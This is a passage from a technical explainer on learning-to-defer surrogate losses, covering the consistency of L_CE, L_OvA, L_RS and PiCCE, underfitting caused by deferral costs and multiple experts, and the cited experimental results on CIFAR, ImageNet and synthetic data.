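This proof covers only $L_{CE}$. Mao, Mohri and Zhong credit the 2023 paper with showing the same for $L_{OvA}$. The twelve-case example also gives a direct argument for $L_{OvA}$. No linear classifier fits all twelve labels, so the logistic regression has a single best solution, and that solution is wrong at $x=2$. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* notes that a lack of realizable-consistency can cause significant difficulties even for simple linear models.

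### Why the error bounds don't help

The 2023 bound by Mao and colleagues limits a system's excess error by its excess surrogate loss. It also covers restricted classes, but for those it adds the *minimizability gap*, which is the lowest average loss in the class minus the lowest average loss training could achieve by setting the scores separately at each $x$.

In the twelve-case example, the lowest total $L_{CE}$ is 13.86 with separate scores at each $x$ and 16.73 with linear scores, a gap of about 0.24 per case. Even if training finds the exact minimum for linear scores, the bound on the excess error is $2\sqrt2\sqrt{0.24}$, or about 1.4, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

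In ordinary classification, the gap vanishes on realizable data if the class contains every multiple of its own scores, as linear classes do. Scaling up a perfect classifier's scores then brings the cross-entropy toward zero. Mao, Mohri and Zhong point out that this argument fails for deferral, so a loss can have a bound of this kind without being realizable-consistent. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) makes the same point.

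### The conflict with convexity

Other convex losses have the same limitation. Mozannar and colleagues proved that, even when a linear classifier and a linear rejector can together make no errors, no efficient algorithm can always find a pair with error clearly below 50%. The proof assumes that NP and RP, two classes of computational problems, are different, as most computer scientists believe.

The proof turns a problem already known to be hard into a deferral problem. Suppose the human answers "healthy" on every film. The team answers "sick" only if the classifier predicts "sick" and the rejector keeps the film. If both rules are linear, the films the team calls "sick" lie in the overlap of two half-spaces (a half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary). Training a perfect team therefore means finding two half-spaces whose overlap contains all the sick films and no healthy ones.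 In 2011 Khot and Saket proved that this is hard, even if the answer only has to be slightly better than guessing.

Both $L_{CE}$ and $L_{OvA}$ (with the logistic loss) are convex in the parameters of a linear model, so standard methods can minimise them efficiently. If a convex loss were realizable-consistent for linear scores, minimising it would solve the hard problem efficiently, so Mozannar and colleagues conclude that no such loss exists under the same assumption. A loss with this guarantee must therefore be non-convex, and gradient descent may fail to find its minimum.

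The penalty on deferred cases is the only cause of the failure in the twelve-case example. The hardness result doesn't explain this failure, because it applies to worst-case data with many features. In this example, trying every pair of thresholds would find a perfect team.

### Removing the label term

Setting $\alpha=0$ in the weighted loss $L_{CE}^{\alpha}$ removes this penalty, because the label term then disappears on records the human got right.

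Mozannar and Sontag tested this in 2020 on simulated data with ten features. Each of 200 trials had two groups of cases in random proportions. The features for each combination of group and label followed a Gaussian distribution with a random mean and random variances. The best rule for one of the groups was linear, and the simulated human followed it. The classifier and rejector also had to be linear, and each trial used 1,000 cases for training and 1,000 for testing.

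They compared $L_{CE}^{\alpha}$ for $\alpha=0$, 0.5 and 1 with compare-confidence, a mixture-of-experts loss and an oracle. The oracle trained its classifier only on the group the human had no rule for, and used every training case's group to train the rejector.

| $\alpha=0$ compared with | Average difference in system accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Compare-confidence | 6.39 | 3.71 to 9.06 |
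| Mixture of experts | 2.01 | 0.14 to 4.06 |
| Oracle | 0.22 | −1.71 to 2.15 |

With $\alpha=0.5$ or $\alpha=1$, the model only matched compare-confidence. Mozannar and Sontag explain that if the loss has any label term on the cases the human gets right, the model is trained to fit those labels, and a linear model can't both fit them and adapt to the human.

The twelve-case example has an equally narrow range of good weights. Minimising over the deferral score first leaves a logistic regression in which each of the ten cases at $x=3$ has weight $\alpha$. Its solution is right at both $x=1$ and $x=2$ only if $\alpha$ is below 1/30. A search over $\alpha$ values of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 would find a perfect team only at 0.

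But $\alpha=0$ causes too many deferrals when the human is often right on cases the classifier should keep. Suppose the classifier could be right on every film of a certain kind, and the human is right on a random 70% of them. The weight on the label is then $0.3+0.7\alpha$ and the weight on deferral is 0.7, so the model keeps these films only if $\alpha$ is above 4/7 (about 0.57). With $\alpha=0$ it defers them all, and the error on them rises from zero to 30%.

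If the data also include a conflict like the one in the twelve-case example, no single weight works, because the classifier needs a weight near zero to specialise and a weight above 0.57 to keep its own cases.

A higher deferral threshold $\tau$ can sometimes fix this. With $\alpha=0$, the deferral score on these films exceeds the label score by only $\log(0.7/0.3)=0.85$. On films where the human is never wrong, the difference can be much larger. A threshold of 1 would then return the first kind to the classifier and leave the second with the human.

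### The 2023 tests with linear models

Mozannar and colleagues tested the losses on synthetic data for which a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule could together make no errors. They drew two random half-spaces in 30 dimensions. One divided the cases between classifier and human, and the other determined the labels on the classifier's side. On the human's side the labels were random, but the simulated human always predicted them correctly. On the classifier's side the human was wrong 30% of the time.

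They also ran tests on noisy data, where no combination of classifier and human is perfect, and on CIFAR-10 with a network of only three layers. The human in the CIFAR-10 test knew five of the ten classes perfectly and guessed on the rest. The table gives system accuracy in per cent, including results for their own realizable surrogate $L_{RS}$, which can be low on a case if the classifier favours the right label or the system defers to a human who is correct, without requiring both.

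| Method | Linear, perfect team exists | Linear, noisy data | CIFAR-10, small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_{RS}$ | 97.9 | 87.9 | 79.5 |
| $L_{CE}$ | 89.1 | 82.8 | 78.5 |
| $L_{OvA}$ | 91.8 | 83.9 | 78.6 |
| Compare-confidence | 91.8 | 83.6 | 62.1 |
| Selective prediction | 88.2 | 79.7 | 74.7 |
| Differentiable triage | 87.0 | 77.0 | 74.9 |
| Mixture of experts | 99.2 | 77.4 | 55.0 |

If the two sides are equally common, the human alone gets 85% of the cases right in the first test. $L_{CE}$ adds only about 4 points, although the classifier and human together could have got every case right. Mozannar and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, and neither standard loss came close to zero error, so too little data doesn't explain the failure.

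$L_{OvA}$ and compare-confidence have the same accuracy in the first test and differ by only 0.3 points in the second. We'd expect this, because the two methods are nearly the same for linear models.

The mechanism probably differs somewhat from the twelve-case example. In that example, the deferred cases all had the same label and pulled the classifier in one direction. Here their labels are random, so no classifier can fit them, and confident label scores on them increase the loss. A linear model can't produce confident scores on one side and cautious scores on the other, because the same coefficients apply to both. Training therefore keeps the scores small everywhere. On its own side, the classifier then gives low-confidence scores to cases near its boundary, even if it labels them correctly, and the rejector sends many of them to a human who is wrong 30% of the time.

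$L_{CE}$ still did poorly when Mozannar and colleagues used validation data to choose $\alpha$ from 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The human was right on 70% of the cases on the classifier's side, so by the calculation above, of these values only $\alpha=1$ would keep those cases there at the default threshold. The paper describes a search over $\tau$ for $L_{RS}$ but only a search over $\alpha$ for $L_{CE}$, so a better threshold for $L_{CE}$ might have reduced the gap.

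On the noisy data, $L_{RS}$ is still 4 to 5 points ahead of the two standard losses, although its guarantee no longer applies. For one noisy setting with 1,000 training cases, the paper reports error rates of 21.4% for $L_{CE}$, 17.8% for $L_{RS}$, and 11.2% for an exact search for the linear pair with the fewest training errors. The best possible error was 7.5%, so switching from $L_{CE}$ to $L_{RS}$ removed only about a quarter of the excess error of $L_{CE}$.

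### The mixture-of-experts result

Mozannar and colleagues write that all earlier methods fail on the realizable data, but their own table gives the mixture-of-experts loss 99.2%, the highest accuracy of any method. This agrees with the theory, since Mozannar and Sontag had already proved in 2020 that the loss is realizable-consistent for linear models. In their version, it is

$$L_{mix}=-(1-\rho)\log\tilde p_y+\rho\,\mathbb{1}[m\neq y],$$

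where $\rho$ is the probability of deferring, which comes from separate scores. The factor $1-\rho$ removes the penalty on deferred cases. If the human is right, $\rho=0.98$ and the classifier can't tell two labels apart, the loss is $0.02\times0.69=0.014$. At the start of this section, $L_{CE}$ was 4.63 for the same classifier and the same probability of deferral.

On noisy data, however, the loss had the second-lowest accuracy. It compares the classifier's cross-entropy with the human's error rate, which are on different scales. Suppose the best label is right 70% of the time, the other label 30%, and the human is right 50% of the time. The classifier should answer, but its cross-entropy is at least 0.61, which is more than the human's error of 0.5, so the loss is lowest when the model defers. The loss is also non-convex, so training may stop at a poor solution.

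In the CIFAR-10 test, the mixture-of-experts system was right on 55% of the images. A human who knows five classes and guesses on the other five is also right on 55%, so the model probably deferred everything. In Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10, by contrast, a model never deferred unless the human knew at least eight classes. As training went on, the classifier's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the human's stayed the same, so answering always looked better than deferring. Removing the penalty on deferred cases is therefore not enough to make a loss usable.

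### A small neural network

The standard losses fell only slightly behind with the three-layer network. With a human who knew five classes, $L_{RS}$ was 1.0 points ahead of $L_{CE}$ and 0.9 ahead of $L_{OvA}$. The table has no error margins, so these gaps could be partly chance. But Mozannar and colleagues also varied the number of classes the human knew, and $L_{RS}$ averaged 0.8 points ahead of the second-best method, with a largest lead of 2.8 points.

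A three-layer network is small for this task but much more flexible than a linear model. It can learn separate features for many of the classes, so ignoring the human's five classes frees less capacity for the others. The human's accuracy also depends on the class, which makes it easier for the network to learn which images to defer.

Compare-confidence was more than 16 points behind both standard losses in this test. Most of that gap must come from poor deferral decisions, because selective prediction trains its classifier in the same way and still reached 74.7%. Perhaps compare-confidence overestimated the human's accuracy. The gap is therefore not evidence that the standard losses adapted the classifier to the human. The lead of about 4 points that $L_{CE}$ and $L_{OvA}$ have over selective prediction is a fairer measure of what joint training adds, and part of that lead comes from information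 about which classes the human is good at.

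## When deferral costs or several experts weaken the classifier

Even a network with ample capacity can learn a poor classifier. When deferral has a cost, or the system can choose among several experts, the loss can dilute the label targets that train the classifier.

### A charge for each consultation

A radiologist's time costs money, so a hospital may want to defer only when the gain in accuracy is large enough. Let $c_0$ be a fixed penalty for each deferral, measured in errors. With $c_0=0.1$, ten deferrals count as much as one wrong diagnosis. The best rule is to defer when the human's probability of being right exceeds the probability of the most likely label by at least $c_0$.

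The cost-sensitive form of $L_{CE}$ can include this charge, but it then puts weight on wrong labels when the human is wrong. The weight on each action is the largest cost for that record minus the action's own cost. When the human is wrong, deferring costs $1+c_0$, a wrong label costs 1 and the true label costs 0. The true label therefore gets weight $1+c_0$, and every wrong label gets weight $c_0$ instead of 0. The total weight on wrong labels grows with their number, as the table shows for $c_0=0.1$.

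| Number of labels | Weight on the true label | Total weight on wrong labels | Share on the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 92% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 55% |
| 100 | 1.1 | 9.9 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 99.9 | 1% |

The effect is small when the only labels are "healthy" and "sick", but with 100 labels the ideal softmax output for the true label is only 0.1, even when the film leaves no doubt about the diagnosis.

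Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, identified this effect as a form of label smoothing, a technique that moves part of the training target from the true label to all labels. They write the loss as

$$-\log p_y-c_0\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k-\mathbb{1}[m=y]\log p_{\text{defer}},$$

where the middle term does the smoothing. Their version uses $1+c_0$ as the largest cost on every record, so it smooths every record. Mozannar and Sontag's original takes the largest cost on each record separately, which leaves the records the human got right unsmoothed. The damage is then confined to the records the human got wrong, but those are the cases that most need a good classifier.

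The loss is still Bayes-consistent, because the charge adds the same amount to every label and leaves their order unchanged. But that order is hard to learn from limited data. Suppose a record has 100 possible labels, the human got it wrong, and the network gives deferral no probability. If the network spreads its probability evenly over the labels, the loss is 50.7. Learning the label perfectly lowers it only to 49.1, whereas with ordinary cross-entropy the loss would fall from 4.6 to nearly zero.

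Narasimhan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, with a small 8-layer network as the classifier and a 32-layer network as the expert. As they raised $c_0$ from 0 towards 1, the classifier's accuracy fell sharply and its output probabilities became more even. Accuracy fell even on the training images, so the problem is underfitting. They show these accuracies only in plots, without exact numbers.

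*Mitigating Underfitting in Learning to Defer with Consistent Losses* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reports results for a 28-layer network on CIFAR-100. The simulated human was right 94% of the time on 50 classes and guessed on the other 50. The table shows the average cost in per cent, including both errors and deferral costs.

| Charge $c_0$ | $L_{CE}$ | $L_{OvA}$ | $L_{ASM}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
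| 0.1 | 22.18 | 24.69 | 22.11 |
| 0.2 | 25.37 | 31.45 | 26.30 |
| 0.3 | 31.65 | 42.66 | 30.65 |
| 0.4 | 35.32 | 50.65 | 35.11 |

The charges account for little of this increase. At $c_0=0.4$, the $L_{CE}$ system deferred about 13% of the images, which adds 5 points. Without the charges, its error rate is about 30%, compared with 20% at $c_0=0.1$. Calculated the same way, the error rate for $L_{OvA}$ rises from 22% to 41%.

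### Why one-vs-all suffers too

A charge for deferral affects the label scores in $L_{OvA}$, even though the loss treats each label as a separate yes/no question. The original loss has no charge, and adding one directly doesn't work because the "yes" side of the deferral question would get weight $-c_0$ on a record the human got wrong. Training could then lower the loss without limit by making the deferral score ever more negative.

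Narasimhan and colleagues therefore raised all the weights enough that none was negative. This adds $c_0\,\phi(g_k)$ to the loss for every wrong label $k$, which weakly trains the classifier to answer "yes" when the image doesn't have that label. With 100 equally common labels and $c_0=0.1$, only 10% of the "yes" weight for a label comes from images that have it. When the loss is minimized, the sigmoid of a label's score is $(P(Y=k\mid x)+c_0)/(1+c_0)$ instead of the label's probability, $P(Y=k\mid x)$.

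### Adding the charge after training

The deferral cost affects whether the classifier or an expert should answer, but not which label is most probable. Narasimhan and colleagues therefore train the classifier without it and propose two ways to account for it afterwards.

*Threshold correction* works as follows:

1. Train one network with a softmax over the labels and a separate sigmoid $\hat q$ for the human's probability of being right. The loss is the same as the later one by Montreuil and colleagues, with $\lambda=1$.
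2. For a new case, compute the top label's probability and $\hat q(x)$.
3. Defer if $\hat q(x)-c_0\ge\max_k p_k(x)$.

If the top label has probability 0.75 and the human is correct with probability 0.82, the system defers when the penalty for deferring is 0.05 but answers itself when the penalty is 0.1. The hospital can change this penalty without retraining.

The excess cost of the resulting rule is at most

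$$(1+c_0)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k|P(Y=k\mid x)-p_k(x)|\Big]+2\,\mathbb{E}\big[|q(x)-\hat q(x)|\big],$$

so the method is safe if both sets of probabilities are accurate.

*Rejector training* avoids the need for accurate probabilities. It first trains a network with $L_{CE}$ and no charge, then freezes the label scores. It next trains only the difference $r(x)$ between the deferral score and the highest label score, with the loss

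$$\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y]\,\phi(r)+\big(c_0+\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\big)\,\phi(-r).$$

A classifier error pushes $r$ up, towards deferral, while a human error or the charge $c_0$ pushes it down. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 25% of one kind of film and the human on 10%. At $c_0=0.1$ the upward weight is 0.25 and the downward weight is 0.10 + 0.1 = 0.20, so the system defers. At $c_0=0.2$ the downward weight rises to 0.30, so the classifier answers.

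Narasimhan and colleagues compared these methods with $L_{CE}$ and $L_{OvA}$ on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The experts were larger networks trained on only some of the classes, such as the dogs in ImageNet. Both methods were more accurate than the standard losses at most deferral rates, especially low ones. When the charge for deferring was high, the standard losses did much worse than the small network trained alone without the option to defer.

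Threshold correction was slightly better than rejector training on the photographs. Rejector training was better on synthetic data with a linear classifier, because the classifier could not estimate the label probabilities well.

Both methods keep the weaknesses of the first-stage classifier because they never adapt it to the charge for deferring. If training without a charge made the classifier less accurate on cases the human handles well, a high charge returns some of those cases to it. A small classifier may therefore lose more from this approach than a large one, which has less need to specialise.

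### Smoothing only the top label

Liu and colleagues wanted to keep joint training but remove the smoothing. They observed that the deferral rule compares the human only with the most probable label, so the extra weight $c_0$ is needed only on that label.

Nobody knows the most probable label in advance, so their loss uses whichever label the network currently ranks first. For cross-entropy it is

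$$L_{CE+}=-\log p_y-c_0\,\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\log\max_{k\le K}p_k-(1-c_0)\,\mathbb{1}[m=y]\log p_{\text{defer}}.$$

In the earlier example, a record has 100 possible labels, the charge for deferring is 0.1 and the human is wrong. If the network already ranks the true label first, that label gets all the weight. If the network ranks another label first, the true label gets a weight of 1 and the other label gets 0.1, so the true label has 91% of the total weight instead of 10%.

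At the minimum of the loss, the top label's weight is $P_{\text{top}}+c_0(1-q)$ and the deferral weight is $(1-c_0)q$, where $P_{\text{top}}$ is the top label's probability and $q$ is the probability that the human is right. Adding $c_0q$ to both weights shows that the classifier defers when $q$ exceeds $P_{\text{top}}+c_0$, which is the optimal rule. In the earlier example of 100 films, the best label is right on 60 and the human on 70. With a deferral charge of $c_0=0.1$, the two choices are equally good, and both weights are 0.63.

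Liu and colleagues prove that the loss is Bayes-consistent, as are the corresponding versions of $L_{OvA}$ and $L_{ASM}$. The proof concerns the global minimum, but the loss can have other minima because it depends on the network's current ranking. Suppose two labels have probabilities 0.50 and 0.45, the human is always wrong on these cases, and the charge is 0.1. If the network ranks the second label first, that label's weight becomes 0.55, so gradient descent can settle on the wrong order. This can happen only if the two probabilities differ by less than $c_0(1-q)$, which limits the harm.

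In the CIFAR-100 test, the charge had little effect on the average cost of the corrected losses. As $c_0$ rose from 0.1 to 0.4, the average cost rose from 20.56% to 24.41% with $L_{CE+}$, from 22.86% to 25.20% with the corrected $L_{OvA}$, and from 21.71% to 23.42% with the corrected $L_{ASM}$. At the highest charge, the corrected $L_{ASM}$ deferred only 2% of the images, so a system that answers almost everything itself has an average cost of about 23%, compared with 35% and 51% for the uncorrected $L_{CE}$ and $L_{OvA}$.

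The gaps were smaller on CIFAR-10, as we'd expect with only ten labels. At $c_0=0.4$, with data augmentation, the correction lowered the cost from 19.24% to 15.20% for $L_{CE}$ and from 13.68% to 12.34% for $L_{OvA}$. At $c_0=0.1$ without augmentation, the correction made no difference for $L_{CE}$.

Liu and colleagues left the methods of Narasimhan and colleagues out of their comparison because those methods require retraining. This is true of rejector training, but threshold correction needs no retraining. It is also simpler, so a hospital with a charge for consultations has good reason to try it first.

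### Several experts

A hospital may have several radiologists with different strengths, in which case the system must choose whom to ask as well as when to defer. Verma, Barrejon and Nalisnick (2023), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, extended both standard losses to this setting. The model has one deferral score for each of $J$ experts, and the softmax version is

$$-\log p_y-\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathbb{1}[m_j=y]\log p_{\text{defer},j},$$

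where $m_j$ is the answer of expert $j$. Every correct expert adds a term, and all the terms share one softmax. With $q_j(x)$ for the probability that expert $j$ is right, the label outputs at the minimum are

$$p_k(x)=\frac{P(Y=k\mid x)}{1+\sum_j q_j(x)}.$$

If the label is certain and nine experts are always right, the true label's output is only 0.1, and each expert's is also 0.1.

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *When More Experts Hurt* that this makes underfitting inherent with several experts, even if consulting them is free. A good system should never do worse with more experts, because it can ignore the new ones. But each added expert increases the divisor and narrows the gap between the most probable label and its rivals. On the films where the two most probable diagnoses have probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, the gap between their outputs is 0.18 with one radiologist who is right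 70% of the time and 0.04 with nine such radiologists, even if all nine always give the same answer.

The shrinking gap is probably not the whole explanation, though. The first diagnosis still has twice the output of the second, so the difference between their scores stays the same. Montreuil and colleagues point to the size of the training steps instead. The slope for label $k$ on a record is

$$(1+n)\,p_k-\mathbb{1}[k=y],$$

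where $n$ is the number of correct experts. If six of eight experts are right, the record has seven times the total weight it would have in ordinary classification. Cases that most experts get right tend to be easy, so training concentrates on them and neglects the cases where the classifier matters most.

Neither explanation applies to the one-vs-all loss. It treats each label and each expert as a separate yes-or-no question, so the label probabilities that minimize it are the true ones however many experts there are, and extra experts don't enlarge the slopes for the labels. Yet its accuracy fell the most in the tests by Liu and colleagues. This may be because each expert adds another question to the loss, which increases the experts' influence on the layers they share with the classifier. No experiment in these papers isolates that cause.

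### Picking one correct expert

The remedy in *When More Experts Hurt* is PiCCE, short for "Pick the Confident and Correct Expert". On each record, it takes the experts who were right and keeps only the one with the highest deferral score:

$$L_{PiCCE}=-\log p_y-\log p_{\text{defer},j^*},\qquad j^*=\arg\max_{j:\,m_j=y}g_{\text{defer},j}.$$

If no expert was right, the second term disappears. There are never more than two terms, so the divisor in the label outputs is at most 2. When nine experts are correct and the label is certain, the true label's output is 0.5 instead of 0.1.

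Choosing the highest-scoring expert from only the correct ones keeps the loss continuous, because when one correct expert's score overtakes another's, their terms are equal at that moment. If the loss used the highest-scoring expert overall and then checked the answer, it would jump whenever a wrong expert's score overtook a correct one's, and gradient descent can't follow a jump.

Liu and colleagues tested PiCCE on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with simulated experts, each best at a few kinds of animal or breeds of dog. They also tested it on microscope images of mouse bone, with answers from eight professional annotators. The table shows the system error as a percentage, averaged over three runs.

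| Data | Experts | $L_{CE}$ | PiCCE, softmax | $L_{OvA}$ | PiCCE, one-vs-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 18.48 | 18.32 | 19.46 | 19.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 21.13 | 18.11 | 22.91 | 18.63 |
| ImageNet | 4 | 42.74 | 42.10 | 45.77 | 42.41 |
| ImageNet | 20 | 48.00 | 41.32 | 66.56 | 42.25 |
| Mouse bone | 2 | 15.17 | 15.23 | 14.91 | 14.06 |
| Mouse bone | 8 | 16.72 | 13.35 | 16.72 | 13.03 |

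With the standard losses, adding experts increased the error on all three datasets. With PiCCE, the error decreased slightly on the photographs and by 1 to 2 points on the bone images. Classifier accuracy fell with the standard losses and stayed roughly constant with PiCCE.

Liu and colleagues prove that PiCCE is Bayes-consistent if adding the best expert to any group raises the chance that someone in the group is right by more than adding any other expert would. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. They consider it mild, but experts whose correct answers overlap can violate it, and PiCCE can then choose the wrong expert. For example, 100 films might look the same to the model, with no label right on more than 40 of them.

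| Films | Correct experts |
|---|---|
| 1–30 | Ana and Ben |
| 31–60 | Ana and Cleo |
| 61–75 | Ben |
| 76–90 | Cleo |
| 91–100 | None |

Ana is the best choice, with 60 correct answers against 45 each for Ben and Cleo. If the model ranks Ana first, PiCCE credits her with 60 films and the others with 15 each. If it ranks her last, Ben and Cleo get 45 each and she gets none. The total credit is 90 either way, and the loss is lower when fewer experts share it. Excluding the terms common to both rankings, the loss is 78.1 with Ana first and 62.4 with Ana last. Minimising PiCCE therefore sends these films to Ben or Cleo, who are each right on 45% of them, instead of Ana, who is right on 60%.

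Montreuil and colleagues describe a related problem during training. A correct expert who isn't picked gets a gradient of $2p_{\text{defer},j}$, which lowers that expert's score as if the answer had been wrong, so another expert's small early lead can become permanent. In a synthetic test with a rare specialist, PiCCE never chose the specialist on cases that the specialist and another expert both got right. The loss proposed by Montreuil and colleagues, which uses a separate sigmoid for each expert, chose the specialist 99.4% of the time.

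They also trained a 12-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 8, 16 or 32 simulated experts whose skills largely overlapped. PiCCE's system accuracy stayed at about 86%, while the same network trained alone reached 91%. PiCCE's own classifier was right on 88% to 90% of the images, so deferral made the system less accurate. Their own loss reached about 92%. They designed some of these tests to expose weaknesses in rival losses, so the results show that PiCCE can fail with redundant experts but don't measure how often it does.

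The asymmetric softmax did well with one human but is a poor choice with several. The label scores appear in the formula for every expert, so each added expert disturbs the classifier more. In the same test, its classifier's accuracy fell from 83.1% with 8 experts to 68.0% with 32.

### Telling underfitting from specialisation

A first check for all these problems is to train the same network on the labels alone and compare its accuracy on all cases with that of the deferral system's classifier. In the CIFAR-10 test with 16 experts, the network trained on the labels alone was right on 91.1% of the images, compared with 85.9% for the classifier trained with $L_{OvA}$ and 77.2% for the one trained with the asymmetric softmax.

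A lower figure isn't always bad, because a small classifier may trade accuracy on deferred cases for accuracy on the rest. The comparison therefore has to separate kept cases from deferred ones. The table reuses the example of two equally common kinds of film, where the system keeps A films and defers B films to a human who is right on 90% of them. The underfitted classifier is a new invented case.

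| Classifier | Right on A (kept) | Right on B (deferred) | Right on all films | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained alone | 95% | 60% | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| Specialised | 99% | 30% | 64.5% | 94.5% |
| Underfitted | 88% | 41% | 64.5% | 89.0% |

The specialised and underfitted classifiers have the same accuracy over all films, but only the underfitted one is worse on the films it keeps. To check a real system, one can take the held-out cases that it keeps and compare its classifier's accuracy on them with that of a network trained alone. If the network trained alone is more accurate, using its answers for those cases would improve the system without changing any deferral decisions.

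Poor accuracy on kept cases can also come from too small a model or too little data. One can test whether the charge is responsible by retraining with $c_0=0$ and subtracting the charge when deciding whether to defer. With several experts, the test is to retrain with only the best one. If the classifier's accuracy recovers in either test, the diluted targets were probably the cause.

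## Losses and algorithms that repair the failure

The mixture-of-experts loss $L_{mix}$ doesn't penalise a small classifier for its mistakes on deferred cases, because it multiplies the classifier's cross-entropy by the probability $1-\rho$ that the classifier answers.

Minimizing $L_{mix}$ leads to a perfect team if the model class contains one. When the system errs by deferring to a human who is wrong, $\rho$ is at least one half, so the loss on that record is at least 0.5. When the system errs by answering, $1-\rho$ is at least one half and the true label has probability at most one half, so the loss is at least $0.5\times0.69\approx0.35$. An average loss close enough to zero therefore rules out errors. Multiplying all of a perfect team's scores by a large enough constant brings its loss as close to zero as we like. On the deferred cases, the classifier's cross-entropy grows in proportion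 to the constant, but $1-\rho$ shrinks exponentially, so their product approaches zero.

The argument fails with noisy data because the loss can't approach zero. The mismatch in scale between the classifier's cross-entropy and the human's error rate can then make the model defer too much. The model in the 2020 CIFAR-10 experiments instead deferred too rarely, because the classifier's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the human's stayed the same.

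### One logarithm for the whole team

Mozannar and colleagues put the classifier and the human on the same scale. During training they treat the system's decision as random: it defers with probability $p_{\text{defer}}$ and otherwise picks a label at random according to the label softmax $\tilde p$. The probability that the team is right on a record is then

$$(1-p_{\text{defer}})\,\tilde p_y+\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,p_{\text{defer}}=p_y+\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,p_{\text{defer}}.$$

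The realizable surrogate is minus twice the logarithm of this probability:

$$L_{RS}=-2\log\big(p_y+\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,p_{\text{defer}}\big).$$

$L_{RS}$ averages the likelihoods of the classifier and the human and then takes the logarithm, whereas Madras and colleagues took the logarithm of each likelihood and then averaged. Averaging first removes the mismatch in scale. In the earlier example, where the better of two labels is right 70% of the time and the human 50%, $L_{mix}$ is lowest when the model defers. If the human is equally accurate on both labels, $L_{RS}$ is lowest when the model assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to the labels and 0 to deferral, so the classifier correctly answers.

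When the human is wrong, $L_{RS}$ is twice the ordinary cross-entropy. When the human is right, the loss is the same however the model splits its probability between the true label and deferral. For the film on which the human was right and the model gave deferral 0.98 and each of two labels 0.01, $L_{CE}$ is 4.63 and its slope in the true label's score is −0.98, a strong push to learn the label. $L_{RS}$ is 0.02, and its slope is −0.0002.

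Only the last lines of the cross-entropy procedure change:

```
# training, for one record (x, y, m)
logp = log_softmax(model(x))       # K labels, then deferral
if m == y: loss = -2 * logaddexp(logp[y], logp[K+1])
else:      loss = -2 * logp[y]
```

The softmax denominator must again include the deferral score. One version of the formula in the paper omits it, and training could lower that loss without limit by raising the deferral score. The paper's code uses the full sum.

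### Why a perfect team has the lowest loss

The twelve-case dataset, on which $L_{CE}$ was lower for a team with one error than for any perfect team, shows the difference. The table gives the total loss over all twelve cases when the perfect team's scores are multiplied by a constant.

| Team | Total $L_{RS}$ | Total $L_{CE}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect, original scores | 7.5 | 47.2 |
| Perfect, scores × 2 | 3.0 | 82.8 |
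| Perfect, scores × 5 | 0.16 | 200 |
| Perfect, scores × 10 | 0.001 | 400 |
| One error, lowest $L_{CE}$ | 5.3 | 16.7 |

With the original scores, the team with one error still has the lower $L_{RS}$. Scaling the scores reverses the order, and no team that makes an error can reverse it again, because each error adds at least a fixed amount to the loss. If the human was wrong and the system errs, the true label has probability at most 1/2, so the loss is at least 1.39. If the human was right and the system still errs, some wrong label is at least as probable as the true label and as deferral. The true label and deferral then have a combined probability of at most 2/3, so the loss is at least $-2\log(2/3)=0.81$. A team whose total training loss is below 0.81 therefore makes no errors on the training data.

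The general proof by Mozannar and colleagues follows the same steps. With logarithms to base 2, the smaller of these limits is 1.17, so the loss on a record is never below the system's error on it. (Without the factor of 2 in the loss, the limit would be 0.58.) Suppose that multiplying a model's scores by any constant gives another model in the class, as it does in linear classes. Scaling up the scores of a perfect team then brings the average loss towards zero. The lowest possible loss is therefore zero, and any system that reaches it has zero error.

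### The price of the guarantee

A loss with this guarantee can't be convex for linear scores, because a good linear team is computationally hard to find even when a perfect one exists. Mozannar and colleagues extend the hardness result to noisy data with a simpler construction, in which the human is wrong on every case. Deferral then never helps, so the problem reduces to finding one good half-space with noisy labels, which earlier work had proved hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a linear team that is right on noticeably more than half of the cases, even if some linear team is right on 99% of them.

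$L_{RS}$ isn't convex, as an example with one record and two labels shows. Suppose the human is right. Scores of 5 for the true label, 0 for the other label and −5 for deferral give a loss of 0.013, and so do scores of −5, 0 and 5. Halfway between them, all the scores are zero and the loss is 0.81, whereas a convex loss can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. When the human is right, $L_{RS}$ also isn't convex in the true label's score alone, although the paper describes it as convex in each score separately. As that score rises, the loss falls from one finite level to another, which is impossible for a convex curve.

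On a record the human got right, let $S=p_y+p_{\text{defer}}$. Gradient descent pushes up the true label's score with strength $2p_y(1-S)/S$ and the deferral score with strength $2p_{\text{defer}}(1-S)/S$, so whichever already has the higher probability gets the stronger push. This lets the model specialise, but a chance early lead can also decide whether the model or the human handles a group of cases. Gradient descent still reached zero training error in the linear tests on realizable data.

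A specialised classifier has a further drawback. It may be poor on the deferred cases, which matters if the human is sometimes unavailable, and those cases provide little training signal for a large network. Mozannar and colleagues therefore also use a mixture with ordinary cross-entropy,

$$L_{RS}^{\alpha}=-\alpha\log\big(p_y+\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,p_{\text{defer}}\big)-(1-\alpha)\log\tilde p_y,$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and choose $\alpha$ and the deferral threshold $\tau$ on validation data. In their tests, the system adapted more to the human as $\alpha$ rose, and behaved like selective prediction when $\alpha$ was small.

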